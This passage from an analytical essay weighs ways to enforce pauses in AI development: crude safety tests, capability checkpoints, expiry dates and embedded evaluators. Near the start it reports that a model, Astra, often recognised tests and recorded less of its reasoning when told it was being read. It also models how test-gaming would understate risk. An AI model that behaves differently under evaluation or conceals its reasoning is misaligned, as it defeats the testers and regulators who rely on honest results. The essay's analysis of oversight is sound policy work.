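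The improvement is small, partly because the tests are crude. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten, so a few results hardly distinguish them. The tests also become less frequent. If risk falls at the rates in the four-part scenario described earlier, they come after about ten weeks, seven months, 20 months and six years, so developers who failed the third test would wait more than four years for the next.

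The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't cheat on tests. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If dangerous systems recognised half of the tests and always passed those, the true risk after two passes would be 24 per cent, but developers who trusted the tests would put it at 13 per cent.

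Testing is useful only if developers act on the results. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Developers need to decide before a test what they will do if it is inconclusive, since that isn't the same as failing.

### Capability checkpoints

The capability checkpoints that Pachocki and Carlsmith favour would in principle avoid ending a delay too early or too late, because developers could move on as soon as they met the safety standard for the next level.

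Anthropic found its own checkpoints much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. In doubtful cases Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

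A checkpoint has to specify whether developers must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. An inconclusive test keeps the model off the market only under the first rule.

Anthropic has supported different versions of this rule. Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block a model that reaches a given capability without matching safeguards. But Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. With that burden of proof, the department could rarely stop a model whose risks were merely unclear.

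### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a measure unless somebody renews it. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, for example, lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it. An expiry date protects the public from a failed measure that nobody bothers to repeal, and it makes supporters produce evidence for renewal.

Renewing a temporary measure can become routine. In 1842, the British prime minister Robert Peel reintroduced income tax for three years. The tax still expires every April, and Parliament renews it each year.

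An expiry date can also end a good measure during the dip. If the three-year measure lapsed after two years, legislators would vote on renewal when they could see a loss of 4 units and no gain. The date should fall after the early sign is due, so that they have something besides the loss to judge by. Opponents will have less reason to accept a measure if they can wait for it to lapse, and a developer that expects it to lapse may spend the time until then preparing to speed ahead.

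Fixed dates work less well for AI than for slower-moving industries. If AI progress doubles in speed, a two-year limit holds back twice as much progress as legislators intended. Amodei's proposed waiting period is partly adjustable, since an agency could lengthen it. The agency should also be able to shorten it.

### Embedded evaluators

All these remedies face the problem Tech Trenches raises, that outsiders can't see whether a company is keeping to its own pause. A checkpoint or expiry date makes little difference if the company can secretly continue the work it promised to stop.

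Embedded evaluators could see much more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product.

A complete halt would be the easiest to check. Bostrom imagines inspectors visiting the largest AI data centres to confirm that they are idle. But a company that pauses only pretraining keeps using its computers for other work, so inspectors would have to know what each job was for.

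Anthropic plans to collect records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. If evaluators could read those records, they could check whether anyone had used a new model for forbidden research during the 14-day wait. They could also check the baseline if the company gave them a dated copy of its training schedule before it decided on any delay.

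Evaluators also need to be able to publish what they find. When METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets and security, but it means readers have to trust the evaluator's summary.

Mowshowitz doubts that audits of companies' risk reports will have much force. He thinks a company could mislead the auditors fairly easily if it wanted to, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Under its current policy, Anthropic appoints the outside experts who review its reports. Amodei's proposed law would be stronger, because a government agency or a government-licensed auditor would do the testing.

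Even honest evaluators with full access can only report what they see. If they found that a company had ended its pause early, customers and investors might object, but the training would continue unless the company gave in or a regulator had the power to stop it.
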